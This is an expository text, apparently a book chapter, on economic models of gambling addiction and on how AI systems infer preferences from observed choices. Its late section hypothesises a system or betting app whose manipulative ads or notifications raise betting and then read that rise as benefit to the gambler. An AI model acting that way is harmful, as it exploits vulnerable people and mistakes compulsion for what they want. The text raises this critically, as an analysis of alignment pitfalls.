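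If she gambles this year, she will do so next year too, because −$20 is better than −$50. With q at 0.9, starting is worth 30 − 0.9 × 20, or $12, so she starts. In year 2 she is worse off than if she had never gambled, but stopping would make her worse off still. Becker and Murphy replied similarly to critics who objected that real addicts are unhappy, arguing that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier without what they are addicted to.

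Suppose the government announces a tax that will cost her $20 if she gambles in year 2. Starting is then worth 30 − 0.9 × 40, or −$6, so she never starts. A woman who ignored the future would start anyway, and in year 2 she would pay the tax and keep gambling, since gambling is worth −$40 to her and stopping is worth −$50. The response to an announced price rise can therefore distinguish a rational addict from a short-sighted one.

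In the full model, a person is potentially addicted if gambling more now would lead her to gamble more later. This happens when

(r + 2d) × m > h

where r is the rate at which she discounts the future, m is how much a larger stock raises the value of a little more gambling, and h is how quickly the harm from adding to the stock grows as the stock grows. Impatient people are more prone to addiction because the future harm deters them less. If the effect is strong enough, there is a critical level of the stock. Below it gambling dies out, and above it gambling climbs to a high level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why a temporary crisis can leave someone addicted for good, and why people end strong addictions abruptly.

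Rational addiction is compatible with claim C, that choices fit expected utility over some description of the outcomes. The description now includes a person's history, but her past gambling is a fact before she chooses, so it isn't invented afterwards to explain the bet. The model can't easily explain someone who decides on Sunday to stay away from gambling but gambles on Friday. A rational addict may change her plan when her circumstances change, but not merely because the time has come to carry it out.

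### Testing it at the racetrack

Someone who is addicted and looks ahead should gamble more this year if she gambled a lot last year, and also if she expects to gamble a lot next year. Economists usually test for this with a regression of the form

cₜ = A × cₜ₋₁ + B × cₜ₊₁ − P × priceₜ + other factors

A positive A suggests habit and a positive B suggests foresight. With q below 1, B should be a little smaller than A.

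Mobilia's dissertation, *An economic analysis of addictive behavior* (1990), which preceded her 1993 article, applied the test to betting at American horse tracks from 1950 to 1987. The price was the takeout rate, the share of the stakes that goes to the track and the state before the winners are paid. Betting was positively related to past and future betting, and past betting had the larger effect. A 10% rise in the takeout rate would eventually reduce the amount staked per visitor by roughly 5 to 25%, a larger response than models without addiction implied. Mobilia concluded that betting was addictive, but described the support for rationality as somewhat weaker.

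*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the same test to milk, eggs and oranges and found apparent rational addiction to all three. Its simulations showed that this is likely whenever consumption changes slowly, because last year's and next year's sales then both predict this year's. Total betting at a racetrack probably changes slowly too. A later version of the test, which leaves out future consumption, no longer makes milk look addictive, but Mobilia's results come from the earlier one. Those results are therefore poor evidence that bettors plan their addictions, although they are good evidence that bettors respond to price.

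A cleaner test of habit needs an outside event that makes people gamble more. Guryan and Kearney used winning lottery tickets in Texas. When a shop sells a jackpot ticket, people nearby buy more tickets for a while, and which area gets the winner is random after adjusting for sales. *Lucky Stores, Gambling, and Addiction* (2005) found that the "lucky" shop kept its extra customers, but found no clear evidence that sales across the area stayed higher. Their later paper, *Is Lottery Gambling Addictive?* (2010), found that about half of the initial increase in area sales remained after six months and about 40% after 18 months. Habit may not explain all of this, since neighbours might have kept talking about the win. The test also can't show whether buyers foresaw the habit.

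Whelan (2026), in *Impacts of Gambling / Tax*, a set of university lecture slides, notes that problem gambling rates in England are particularly high among people who play online slots, casino games or betting-shop machines. He thinks these games are harder to explain with a fully rational model than sports betting is, because players have no probabilities to disagree about and are certain to lose in the long run.

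### Craving without foresight

In *An Economic Model of Gambling Behaviour*, Cameron, Ride and Devlin (2022) kept the stock of past gambling but dropped the assumption that gamblers are forward-looking. They wanted to explain why people keep gambling when it makes them worse off, and why the people most likely to start are not always the most likely to be harmed.

For a newcomer, gambling an amount A has a utility of

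aA − bA²/2

where a and b combine the psychological effects with the expected loss of money. If a is positive, a little gambling is worthwhile and too much is not. Past gambling then creates a craving of kS, where k is the person's propensity to crave. If she gambles less than the craving calls for, she suffers a cost of

kS × (A* − A), where A* = (a + kS)/b

Gambling the full amount A* removes the loss of utility from the craving but can never make the craving pleasurable, so an experienced gambler may play mainly for relief. The craving grows with how much and how long she has gambled, and fades slowly if she stops. Cameron and colleagues also assume that people don't consider how gambling now will affect their cravings later, so each person chooses the best amount for the current period, A*.

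To see what follows, let A be hours of play a month, with a = 10 and b = 1, and let half of the stock wear off each month. Utility is in dollars. Four people who differ only in k would then fare as follows:

| Propensity to crave (k) | Hours in the first month | Hours in the long run | Monthly utility in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | $50 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 17 | $28 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 25 | −$63 |
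| 0.6 | 10 | rises until money runs out | increasingly negative |

These people are indistinguishable in their first month. Gambling becomes harmful in the long run when 2k/d is greater than b, and it grows without limit when k/d is greater than b. The third person gets positive utility for five months and is worse off than a non-gambler from the sixth month onward.

The woman in this model keeps gambling because she considers only the present month. Once she is playing 25 hours a month, her stock is 50, and a month without gambling would cost her 15 × 25, or $375, in unsatisfied craving, whereas playing costs her only $63. But the craving would soon fade, so stopping for good would cost her $600 in total, nearly all of it in the first three months, and she would be better off within ten months. A rational addict who cared enough about the future would stop at once.

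The formula for A* also implies that a gambler will relapse after a forced break. If something keeps her away for three months, the stock falls from 50 to about 6, but A* is still about 12 hours, more than when she began. Once she can play again, she does, and climbs back towards 25 hours. Even after the craving has gone entirely, the original attraction remains, so nobody in this model gives up for good unless something else changes, such as their income or how much they enjoy the game. This seems too pessimistic, since some gamblers resolve to stop and succeed.

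In Becker and Murphy's model, a rational addict has more reason to be careful if the effects of craving last longer, other things being equal. But the short-sighted gambler here isn't careful, so she builds up a larger stock and comes to more harm.

Cameron and colleagues say that their predictions are consistent with existing research, but their paper contains no new test. For simplicity, they assume that each gambling session produces its average result, which removes luck from the model. The model therefore treats chasing losses only as a trait that makes a person more prone to craving, and it cannot explain how one evening of heavy losses leads to another.

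### Present bias

The woman in the craving model gives the future no weight at all. A less extreme possibility is *present bias*, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever happens now. In their paper on cigarette taxes, Gruber and Kőszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, describe it as a higher discount rate between this period and the next than between later periods. In the usual formula, she maximises

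utility now + β × (q × utility next year + q² × utility the year after + …)

If β is 1, she discounts like Becker and Murphy's addict. If it is below 1, her ranking of two plans can change as the time to act approaches.

Suppose that the newly separated woman has a β of 0.5 and that the government has announced the tax. This year, starting to gamble is worth 30 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 40, or $12, so she starts. If we had asked her a year earlier, both the pleasure and the harm would have been in the future, and the plan would have been worth

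0.5 × (0.9 × 30 − 0.81 × 40) = −$2.70

She would have wanted to stay away. The outcomes have the same utilities on both dates, and on each date she maximises a weighted sum of them. Present bias is therefore compatible with expected utility at any single moment, but not with one ranking that covers a person's whole life. This reversal does not require distorted probability weighting, unlike those in Barberis's casino model.

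Evidence that addicts look ahead doesn't rule out present bias. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi used monthly data to show that smokers responded to tax increases after legislatures had passed them but before they took effect. They also judged the evidence for time-inconsistent preferences to be strong, because smokers underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for ways to control themselves. A present-biased person takes next year's tax into account, but gives it less weight than she would earlier have wanted to. So even if the future effects Mobilia reported are real, they are evidence only against complete short-sightedness.

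In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) study how such a person's behaviour depends on whether she foresees her own impatience. If she expects to be patient tomorrow, she may see no harm in gambling for one more evening, and she may reason the same way every evening.

### Temptation as a cost

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different explanation, in which a person's preferences never change. Merely having a tempting option available costs her something, even if she resists it. They apply utility to sets of options instead of single outcomes:

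value of a set = highest (u + v) in the set − highest v in the set

Here u is how good an option would be if it were the only one, and v is how tempting it is.

Suppose a gambler's evening at home has a utility u of 10 and a temptation v of 0, while an evening at the casino has a u of 4 and a v of 5. If home is her only option, the evening is worth 10. If the casino is also open, she still stays at home, because 10 is more than 4 + 5, but resisting the temptation reduces the evening's value to 10 − 5, or 5. If the casino's v rises to 8, she goes, because 4 + 8 is more than 10, and the evening is worth 12 − 8, or 4. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of harmful addiction, past consumption widens the gap between what a person does and what she would have chosen if she could have committed herself.

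This model keeps more of expected utility than present bias does. The person has one stable ranking, and the independence axiom still holds for sets of lotteries. But the model drops the principle that, because she can ignore an extra option, it can't make her worse off.

Temptation resembles craving in Cameron and colleagues' model, because not gambling can hurt in both cases. Unlike temptation, however, an unsatisfied craving continues to hurt after the casino closes.

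### Cue-triggered mistakes

All of the models so far treat each bet as the best option by some measure at the time. Bernheim and Rangel dropped this assumption in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). Their theory has three premises: that addicts' use of a substance is often a mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that they understand this and try to manage it. A cue can put a person into a "hot" mode in which he consumes the substance regardless of his preferences. In an earlier version, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), they stress that the cue changes how the brain represents the decision but not the underlying preferences.

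In calm moments, a compulsive gambler can still maximise expected utility by treating his own lapses as one of the risks. Suppose a man's usual way home passes a bookmaker's, and he has a 30% chance of going in and losing control. He thinks this would leave him $100 worse off, so the expected cost of that route is $30. A detour lowers the chance to 5% but takes time that he values at $10, for a total of $15, so he takes the detour. If he valued the extra time at $30, the detour's total would be $35, and he would walk past the shop and accept the risk. His choice of route, rather than what he does after entering the shop, reveals what he wants.

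Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, say that people sometimes consume addictive substances rationally and sometimes by a mistake of this kind. They based their theory on evidence about how drugs interfere with the brain's forecasts of reward, but the rise in the patients' craving when they saw pictures of betting shops gives some support for extending it to gambling.

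If a modeller may call any awkward choice a mistake, the theory can fit any behaviour, just as redescribing outcomes after the fact can. The modeller therefore needs independent evidence that a cue influenced the choice. A later formal treatment, *A foundation for cue triggered behavior*, characterises its model through joint restrictions on choices and other kinds of data.

### Asking to be barred

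In *self-exclusion*, a gambler asks a casino, a bookmaker or a wider scheme to refuse his bets for a fixed period. Whether he asks, when he wants the ban to start and how he behaves during it can help distinguish between the models.

| | Does she ask for a ban? | When should it begin? | What does she do under it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational addict | Only for an outside reason | When she had planned to stop anyway | Keeps to her plan |
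| Short-sighted craver | No | Never | Suffers at first, and returns when it ends |
| Present-biased | Yes, if she foresees her impatience | Later, after one more visit | Looks for a quick way round it |
| Tempted | Yes, even if she always resists | Before the next temptation | Feels relief, if the ban has no gaps |
| Cue-driven | Yes, in a calm moment | At once | Lapses after cues, and regrets it |

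A rational addict gains nothing from a voluntary casino ban that she couldn't get by staying away, and the ban would inconvenience her if her circumstances changed. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with theories in which one side of a personality makes commitments to restrain the other. A rational addict might still sign up for a ban to reassure her husband or to stop the casino's advertising. She might also pay for treatment, because the full model lets people spend money to reduce the stock of past consumption. Seeking therapy is therefore consistent with rational addiction, but giving up something of value purely to lose the option of gambling is evidence against it.

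Some people do give up something for this kind of help, like the sports bettors who would pay a little for an incentive to bet less. The gambler in Ojala and colleagues' study avoided risk because he feared relapsing, as we would expect of someone who knows he is vulnerable to cues. A rational addict would have little reason for such caution, because he has no loss of control to fear.

The other three models all allow for gamblers who are willing to sign up for a ban, so willingness alone doesn't show which model is right. Offering each gambler a choice between a ban that begins now and one that begins next week would be more informative. A present-biased gambler will tend to choose next week, and when next week comes may wish to postpone the ban again. A tempted gambler who is about to pass the casino has good reason to want the ban now, and so does a cue-driven gambler who is calm when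 asked.

Breaches of self-exclusion bans could help to separate temptation from cues. If a ban covers one casino and another is an hour's drive away, a person who is constantly tempted by the second casino gets only partial relief from the ban. A cue-driven person should lapse mainly after a cue, such as an advertisement or a drive past the building. To test this, researchers would need to know what happened just before each attempt to get in, as well as the number of attempts. A breach doesn't show that the request for a ban was insincere, since both present-biased and cue-driven gamblers can mean it when they sign and still try to get in later.

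How people feel in the first weeks is another clue. If the casino's availability was the problem, they should feel better almost immediately. If the problem was craving, they should feel worse before they feel better, as the woman with a stock of 50 would. Some people may well have both problems.

Simple comparisons can mislead about whether a ban reduces gambling. People tend to sign up for a ban when their gambling is at its worst, so many would gamble less a few months later even without one. They have also just decided to stop, and that decision may matter more than how the ban is enforced. A fairer comparison would randomly assign some of the people who ask for a ban to one that is harder to evade. Casino records alone would not be enough, because someone who has moved to an unlicensed website looks the same in them as someone who has stopped.

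## Inferring a gambler's preferences from observed choices

A casino's records show what a gambler did but not why. Many computer programs, such as video apps and personal assistants, have to use a similar history of someone's choices to estimate what he wants. The usual methods assume that people maximise expected utility, apart from some random errors. Applied to a gambler, these methods can produce a precise estimate that is badly wrong.

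### Rewards and noisy choices

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *reward function* defines that reward numerically. Chess has an obvious one, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but it is hard to write one for cleaning a table. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for finding a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour.

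Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had independently developed much the same method. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%.

A program could also copy what people do, but a reward function applies to situations missing from the data, and a program can use it to find better ways of getting what people want. If the reward function is wrong, though, the program may pursue the wrong thing more efficiently than people do.

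People don't make the same choice every time, so the method needs a rule for noise. Under the common *Boltzmann rule*, the chance of choosing an option a grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(a) = e^(β × EU(a)) / (sum of e^(β × EU) over all the options)

Here β is the noise parameter. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. With only two options, A and B, the rule becomes

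P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [V(A) − V(B)]))

where V is the value of an option. This is the *Bradley-Terry rule* for comparisons. Comparisons are also a common source of data for training language models. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the procedure: people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use it to retrain the language model.

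Expected utility enters through V when an option has an uncertain result. In the standard version, which Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, set out before proposing an alternative, every outcome has a list of features and every feature has a weight. The value of an option is the weighted total, averaged over its possible outcomes. For a $10 bet on red, the features could be the money won or lost and the fact of having played. If a dollar has a weight of 1 and playing has a weight of e, then

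V(red) = 18/38 × (10 + e) + 20/38 × (−10 + e) ≈ e − 0.53

The learner must find e, so the method assumes a version of claim C with a fixed description of the outcomes and some added noise.

### A man who bets four times out of five

Suppose a man has many chances to put $10 on red and takes 80% of them. If not betting has a value of 0 and β is 1 per dollar, the Bradley-Terry rule requires

1 / (1 + e^(−V)) = 0.8

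so V is ln 4, or about $1.39. Since he loses 53 cents on an average spin, the learner concludes that he gets about $1.91 worth of enjoyment from each one. By adding up the spins, it values 100 of them at $139 to him, after his losses.

He may be trying to quit, and the bets he turned down may be the times he succeeded. An assistant that relied on this figure would treat each of those refusals as a mistake that cost him $1.39, and it would have a reason to remind him that the casino was open.

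The figure also depends on β, which we assumed. With a β of 0.1, the same behaviour implies a net value of $13.86 a spin, and with a β of 10, only 14 cents. We can estimate β by changing the price. If the casino adds a $1 fee to each spin, the man should bet about 60% of the time with a β of 1, 78% with a β of 0.1, and hardly ever with a β of 10. So better data can solve this part of the problem, at least if the rule is right.

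There are other ways to explain the 20% of bets he turned down. Rawat and Rust describe the usual view in economics, that people respond to things the observer can't see. Perhaps the man was tired on those occasions, in which case refusing was no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who can't rank two options. If we force her to choose and then ask again later, she may reverse her choice, and a learner that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as an error. All three explanations are consistent with him accepting 80% of the bets, but they have different implications for whether he would have been better off betting every time.

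The rule has more trouble if the man also asks the casino to bar him. Suppose he has taken 80 of 100 bets, then asks for a ban that excludes him from 100 future spins. If each spin is worth $1.39 to him, the chance that he would choose the ban is 4⁻¹⁰⁰. With β still at 1, the estimate that best fits all 101 choices is about −1 cent a spin. But this implies that he bets only about half the time, not 80%. A single request for a ban makes the model fit his betting badly, because no single value of a spin explains both.

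### Enjoyment, error or compulsion

Even without the ban, we can explain the man's betting in at least three ways.

- He enjoys the game. He knows the odds, and each spin is worth $1.91 to him as entertainment.
- He misjudges the odds. He gets nothing from playing, but thinks red has a 57% chance, so he expects to gain $1.39 a spin.
- He is compelled. In Bernheim and Rangel's "hot" mode, he bets regardless of his preferences. Each spin leaves him $5 worse off, counting his regret, so he would almost never bet when calm. He must therefore be in the hot mode about 80% of the time.

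Over 100 spins, the man who enjoys the game gains the equivalent of $139, the man who misjudges the odds loses $53, and the compelled man loses $500. To tell them apart, we could change the situation and see how often each one bets. With β at 1, the results would be as follows:

| | Enjoys the game | Misjudges the odds | Compelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual $10 bet | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same bet with a $1 fee | 60% | 60% | 80% |
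| A $1 bet instead of $10 | 87% | 53% | 80% |
| After learning and believing the true odds | 80% | 37% | 80% |
| Away from anything that triggers the hot mode | 80% | 80% | 1% |

(The 37% shows how much noise this value of β implies. A man who knew that he would lose money, and who took no pleasure in the game, would still bet more than a third of the time.)

Each row of the table depends on an assumption. The $1 bet separates enjoyment from error only if a spin is as much fun at low stakes, which may be false. The fee reveals compulsion only if the hot mode makes him ignore the price completely. A real gambler may enjoy the game while also overrating his chances and feeling compelled to play, in which case the results would fall somewhere between the columns.

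Carefully chosen questions can speed up this kind of inference. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) start with a list of possible attitudes to risk and give each the same probability. They ask a person to choose between two risky options, such as investment portfolios, then update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and use the answers so far to pick the next question. They prove that, under mild conditions, the method converges on the right attitude exponentially fast in the number of questions, even though people sometimes answer at random.

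We can do the same with the three explanations. Suppose they are equally likely at first, and the man takes 16 out of 20 bets at $1. The probability that he misjudges the odds falls from 33% to about 3%, but enjoyment and compulsion remain close, at 41% and 57%, so we should ask about the fee next.

This works because the list of candidates is finite. Liu and colleagues restrict their list because different attitudes to risk may rank the available options in the same way. If the true explanation is missing from the list, more questions will only make the learner more confident in a wrong one. A financial adviser's program could ask a gambler about portfolios and correctly find that his attitude to risk is ordinary, but fail to detect that he is about to lose his savings on slot machines.

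### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

More data cannot remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is the procedure that turns what the person wants into what he does, including all his biases and mistakes. His behaviour π is then

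π = p(R)

They suppose that the observer knows the person's behaviour π completely, so he can predict what the person would do in every possible situation. Their theorem states that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores R and always produces π.

So even if we knew how the man would respond to every fee, stake and piece of information, his behaviour would be compatible with loving the game, hating it or caring about nothing, because behaviour determines only the combination of reward and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two kinds of ambiguity that researchers already knew about. The first is harmless: doubling every reward leaves the best choice unchanged, but it also leaves the ranking of options the same. Some other ambiguities disappear if we watch a perfectly rational agent in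 enough different environments, but the ambiguity between reward and planner remains.

It can also greatly reduce the reward the person gets. An assistant's *regret* is how much more reward it could have obtained for the person than it did. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Since the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, watching him doesn't remove this risk.

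### Whether simplicity helps

Scientists constantly face many explanations of the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, would seem to rule out a planner made up to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once we have a program for the gambler's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to turn it into any of these explanations:

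- He wants nothing, and his planner just produces his behaviour.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and he is perfectly rational. Betting is rewarding whenever he bets, and refusing is rewarding whenever he refuses.
- He wants to avoid doing what he does at every moment, and he always picks the worst option.

None of these explanations is useful to an assistant, but all of them are about as simple as an explanation of his behaviour can be. We also can't use simplicity to determine the direction of his preferences. Suppose he likes money and is fairly good at getting it. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner gives a model in which he hates money and is fairly bad at avoiding it. This model produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

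Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably more complex than these. One reason they give is that a sensible explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. They cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, in which people differed over which of the Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If people disagree in this way, how someone divides a gambler's behaviour into wants and mistakes depends on that person as well as on the gambler.

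A good objection to the conjecture is that a sensible explanation may be complex, but so is the brain that produces the gambler's behaviour. The shortest program for that behaviour may represent his real wants and habits. The other explanations, which we build by adding lines to that program, would then be slightly longer, and even a small difference could matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely.

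Critics can also say that the argument proves too much. We could replace the laws of physics with the statement that whatever happened had to happen, yet simplicity seems to work well enough in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper, points out a difference. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which is true. But an assistant that thinks a man loves gambling will act very differently from one that thinks he hates it, even if both predict every bet he makes.

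These objections don't affect the theorem, because it doesn't involve simplicity, but they make it uncertain whether favouring simpler explanations could, in principle, identify the right one. In practice, nobody has a complete record of a gambler's behaviour or can find the shortest program for it, so a learner needs some other assumption about how the gambler's wants lead to his choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that we can't derive from behaviour alone. We make these assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. For example, most people who hear that a man keeps trying to stop gambling will conclude that he doesn't really want to bet, or at least that part of him doesn't.

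Looking at how a person reaches a decision may help us infer their preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could see that she was calculating odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. With a real person, though, we would first have to know which activity in her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

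### Temptation and short-sightedness

One way to supply the missing assumption is to tell the learner which mistakes to expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, was an early attempt. They give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Their learner allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a relative of present bias in which a reward d steps away counts for only

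1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. It estimates the person's utilities, beliefs, noise and discounting together. It also considers whether he is naive or sophisticated about his own temptations.

Evans and colleagues tested a learner that allows for discounting on an imaginary person looking for lunch in a small grid of streets. In three trips, he went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the trip to the café, he took a longer route that avoided walking past a doughnut shop. Because of this detour, the learner put the probability that he preferred the café at 59%, whereas a learner without discounting would conclude that he preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed that he preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

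We can apply the idea to the man at the roulette table. Suppose that k is 1, and that he feels the thrill of a spin at once but the cost, including his regret, one step later. The cost then counts for half when he decides. If the cost is c, the thrill must be worth 1.39 + c/2 to explain his betting, so the true value of a spin is

1.39 + c/2 − c = 1.39 − c/2

The gambler is 89 cents better off per spin if the cost is $1 and 61 cents worse off if it is $4, and his betting is consistent with both. To tell them apart, the learner needs to observe something like the detour to the café, such as an evening when the gambler left his bank card at home. If he never does anything like that, he will look like someone who simply prefers to gamble.

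Evans and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that they judged the learner by whether it agreed with ordinary people, who may share the same mistaken assumptions. People's explanations also changed with what they knew. When they had seen the person choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation of his ending up at the doughnut shop. Without that history, they more often said he liked that shop best or didn't know about a closer one.

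A newer method estimates how far ahead people plan. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they consider all future consequences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On episodes not used for training, accuracy in predicting the next action rose from 55 to 65% for the pedestrians and from 63 to 72% for the drivers.

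This method could help with a gambler who thinks only about the next few spins once he is at the table, much like the short-sighted woman in Cameron and colleagues' craving model. But better predictions don't show that the estimated rewards are right. The method still assumes that, over the spins he considers, he is pursuing what he wants.

### Attitudes to risk

Tung and colleagues replaced expected utility with cumulative prospect theory. Their learner jointly estimates feature weights, loss aversion and probability weighting. They tested it in simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Simulated users compared pairs of actions, and the learner had to infer their preferences from these comparisons.

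When the users followed prospect theory, this learner chose much better actions than one that assumed expected utility. The expected-utility learner seems to have wrongly treated the users' strong reaction to small risks as a difference in what they valued. When the users maximised expected utility, however, the expected-utility learner did best, because the other learner's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the method on real people.

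For a gambler, the improvement could make the inference worse. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function and Barberis's weighting parameter of 0.65 for both gains and losses, a $10 bet on red is as unattractive as a sure loss of $2.22, mainly because of loss aversion. To explain why the man bets 80% of the time, a learner using those figures would infer that he gets about $3.60 worth of enjoyment per spin instead of $1.91, and so that he loves gambling even more. For a lottery ticket, the correction would lower the inferred enjoyment, since overweighting a small chance of winning can explain the purchase without any enjoyment.

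A learner that also estimates loss aversion from the man's bets can't tell it apart from enjoyment, because many combinations of the two fit the bets equally well. For example, if his utility is linear in money and he weights the probabilities correctly, a loss-aversion coefficient of 0.64 would explain his betting even if he got no enjoyment from it. To separate the two, the learner would need to see him take risks outside the casino.

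### Beliefs and experience

A learner can also estimate what a person believes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what will happen. If the learner wrongly assumes that the man knows the odds, it will mistake his optimism about winning for enjoyment of gambling. Evans and colleagues' learner estimates beliefs and preferences together. In one of its examples, a person walks towards a noodle shop that is closed and ends up at a café. The learner allows for the possibility that the person wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

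To separate beliefs from preferences in this way, we usually need Savage's requirement that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on circumstances. Benavoli and colleagues don't impose it, and learn the value of each option directly. Their approach allows for a football fan who enjoys money more when her team wins, but it doesn't reveal how likely she thinks a win is. For the man at the roulette table, it may be easiest to ask him what chance he gives red, though we would then have to assume that he answers honestly and bets accordingly.

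Beliefs can also improve with experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They consider a *no-regret learner*, whose choices satisfy

(total reward from always taking the best action) − (total reward so far) ≤ f(T)

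where T is the number of choices and f(T) grows more slowly than T. The average mistake per choice therefore shrinks towards zero. A program that watches such a person can do well just by assuming that whatever she did last is best for her. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can't reliably learn more than that. Once she has settled on thrillers, her choices don't show whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

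The program can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann rule and her estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. She will still sometimes choose worse options, and how often she does so shows how much worse they are. If the man at the roulette table chose this way, his long-run rate of 80% would again imply that each spin was worth $1.39 to him.

Both versions treat what a person does in the end as the best evidence of what is good for her. This seems reasonable for films, but for gambling disorder we need something close to the opposite. In Cameron and colleagues' model, some people benefit from gambling for the first few months and then come to harm as their craving grows. A program that discounted the early months as exploration and relied on the later ones would take the harmful gambling as evidence of what is good for them. Experience doesn't seem to correct beliefs reliably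 either. The sports bettors in Brown and colleagues' experiment remembered their losses fairly well and still expected to break even.

### Adding compulsion to the model

None of these methods includes a state in which a person acts regardless of what he wants. Discounting and short-sightedness come closest, but they still treat each bet as the best option by his own standards at the time. A learner could instead use Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode. If h is the share of occasions on which the man is in it, then

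P(bet) = h + (1 − h) / (1 + e^(−βV))

With β at 1, his betting rate of 80% is consistent with a spin being worth $1.39 to him if h is 0, nothing if h is 60%, and −$5 if h is about 80%. We can't tell which is right from his choices at the table. But suppose we also know that he bets only 10% of the time when he is calm. Then a spin must be worth about −$2.20 to him, and he must be in the hot mode about 78% of the time at the table. To get this result, we have to know when he is calm without looking at his bets, and assume that his calm choices reflect what he wants.

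The distinction matters most if the program can influence the gambler as well as observe him. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the products, and infers that they really like the products. Similarly, a betting app's notifications might raise the gambler's rate of betting from 80% to 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the value of a spin to him would appear to rise from $1.39 to $2.20, so the notifications would seem to benefit him. In the model with a hot mode, a spin could still be worth −$2.20 to him, and the notifications would have raised the share of time he spends in that mode from 78% to 89%.

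## Language models as predictors of risky choice and as gamblers

A program that only has to predict a gambler's next bet does not need a reward function. It can learn from a large record of choices how often people take each kind of bet, without assuming that they maximise anything. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an early success in a competition to predict choices between gambles, where fairly generic machine-learning programs beat psychologists' theories after training on only 210 pairs of gambles.

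Joshua Peterson and colleagues took this much further in 2021 by collecting people's choices on about 13,000 pairs of gambles, with at least 15 people answering each, and training a neural network on them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, and that it independently arrived at prospect theory's S-shaped value curve. But the value people gave an outcome depended on its context, in ways that no theory had formalised. This is a problem for claim C if outcomes are sums of money, because a utility function has to give the same sum the same value in every choice.

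### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the approach to psychology experiments in general. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on this collection to predict what each participant did next, and called the resulting model Centaur.

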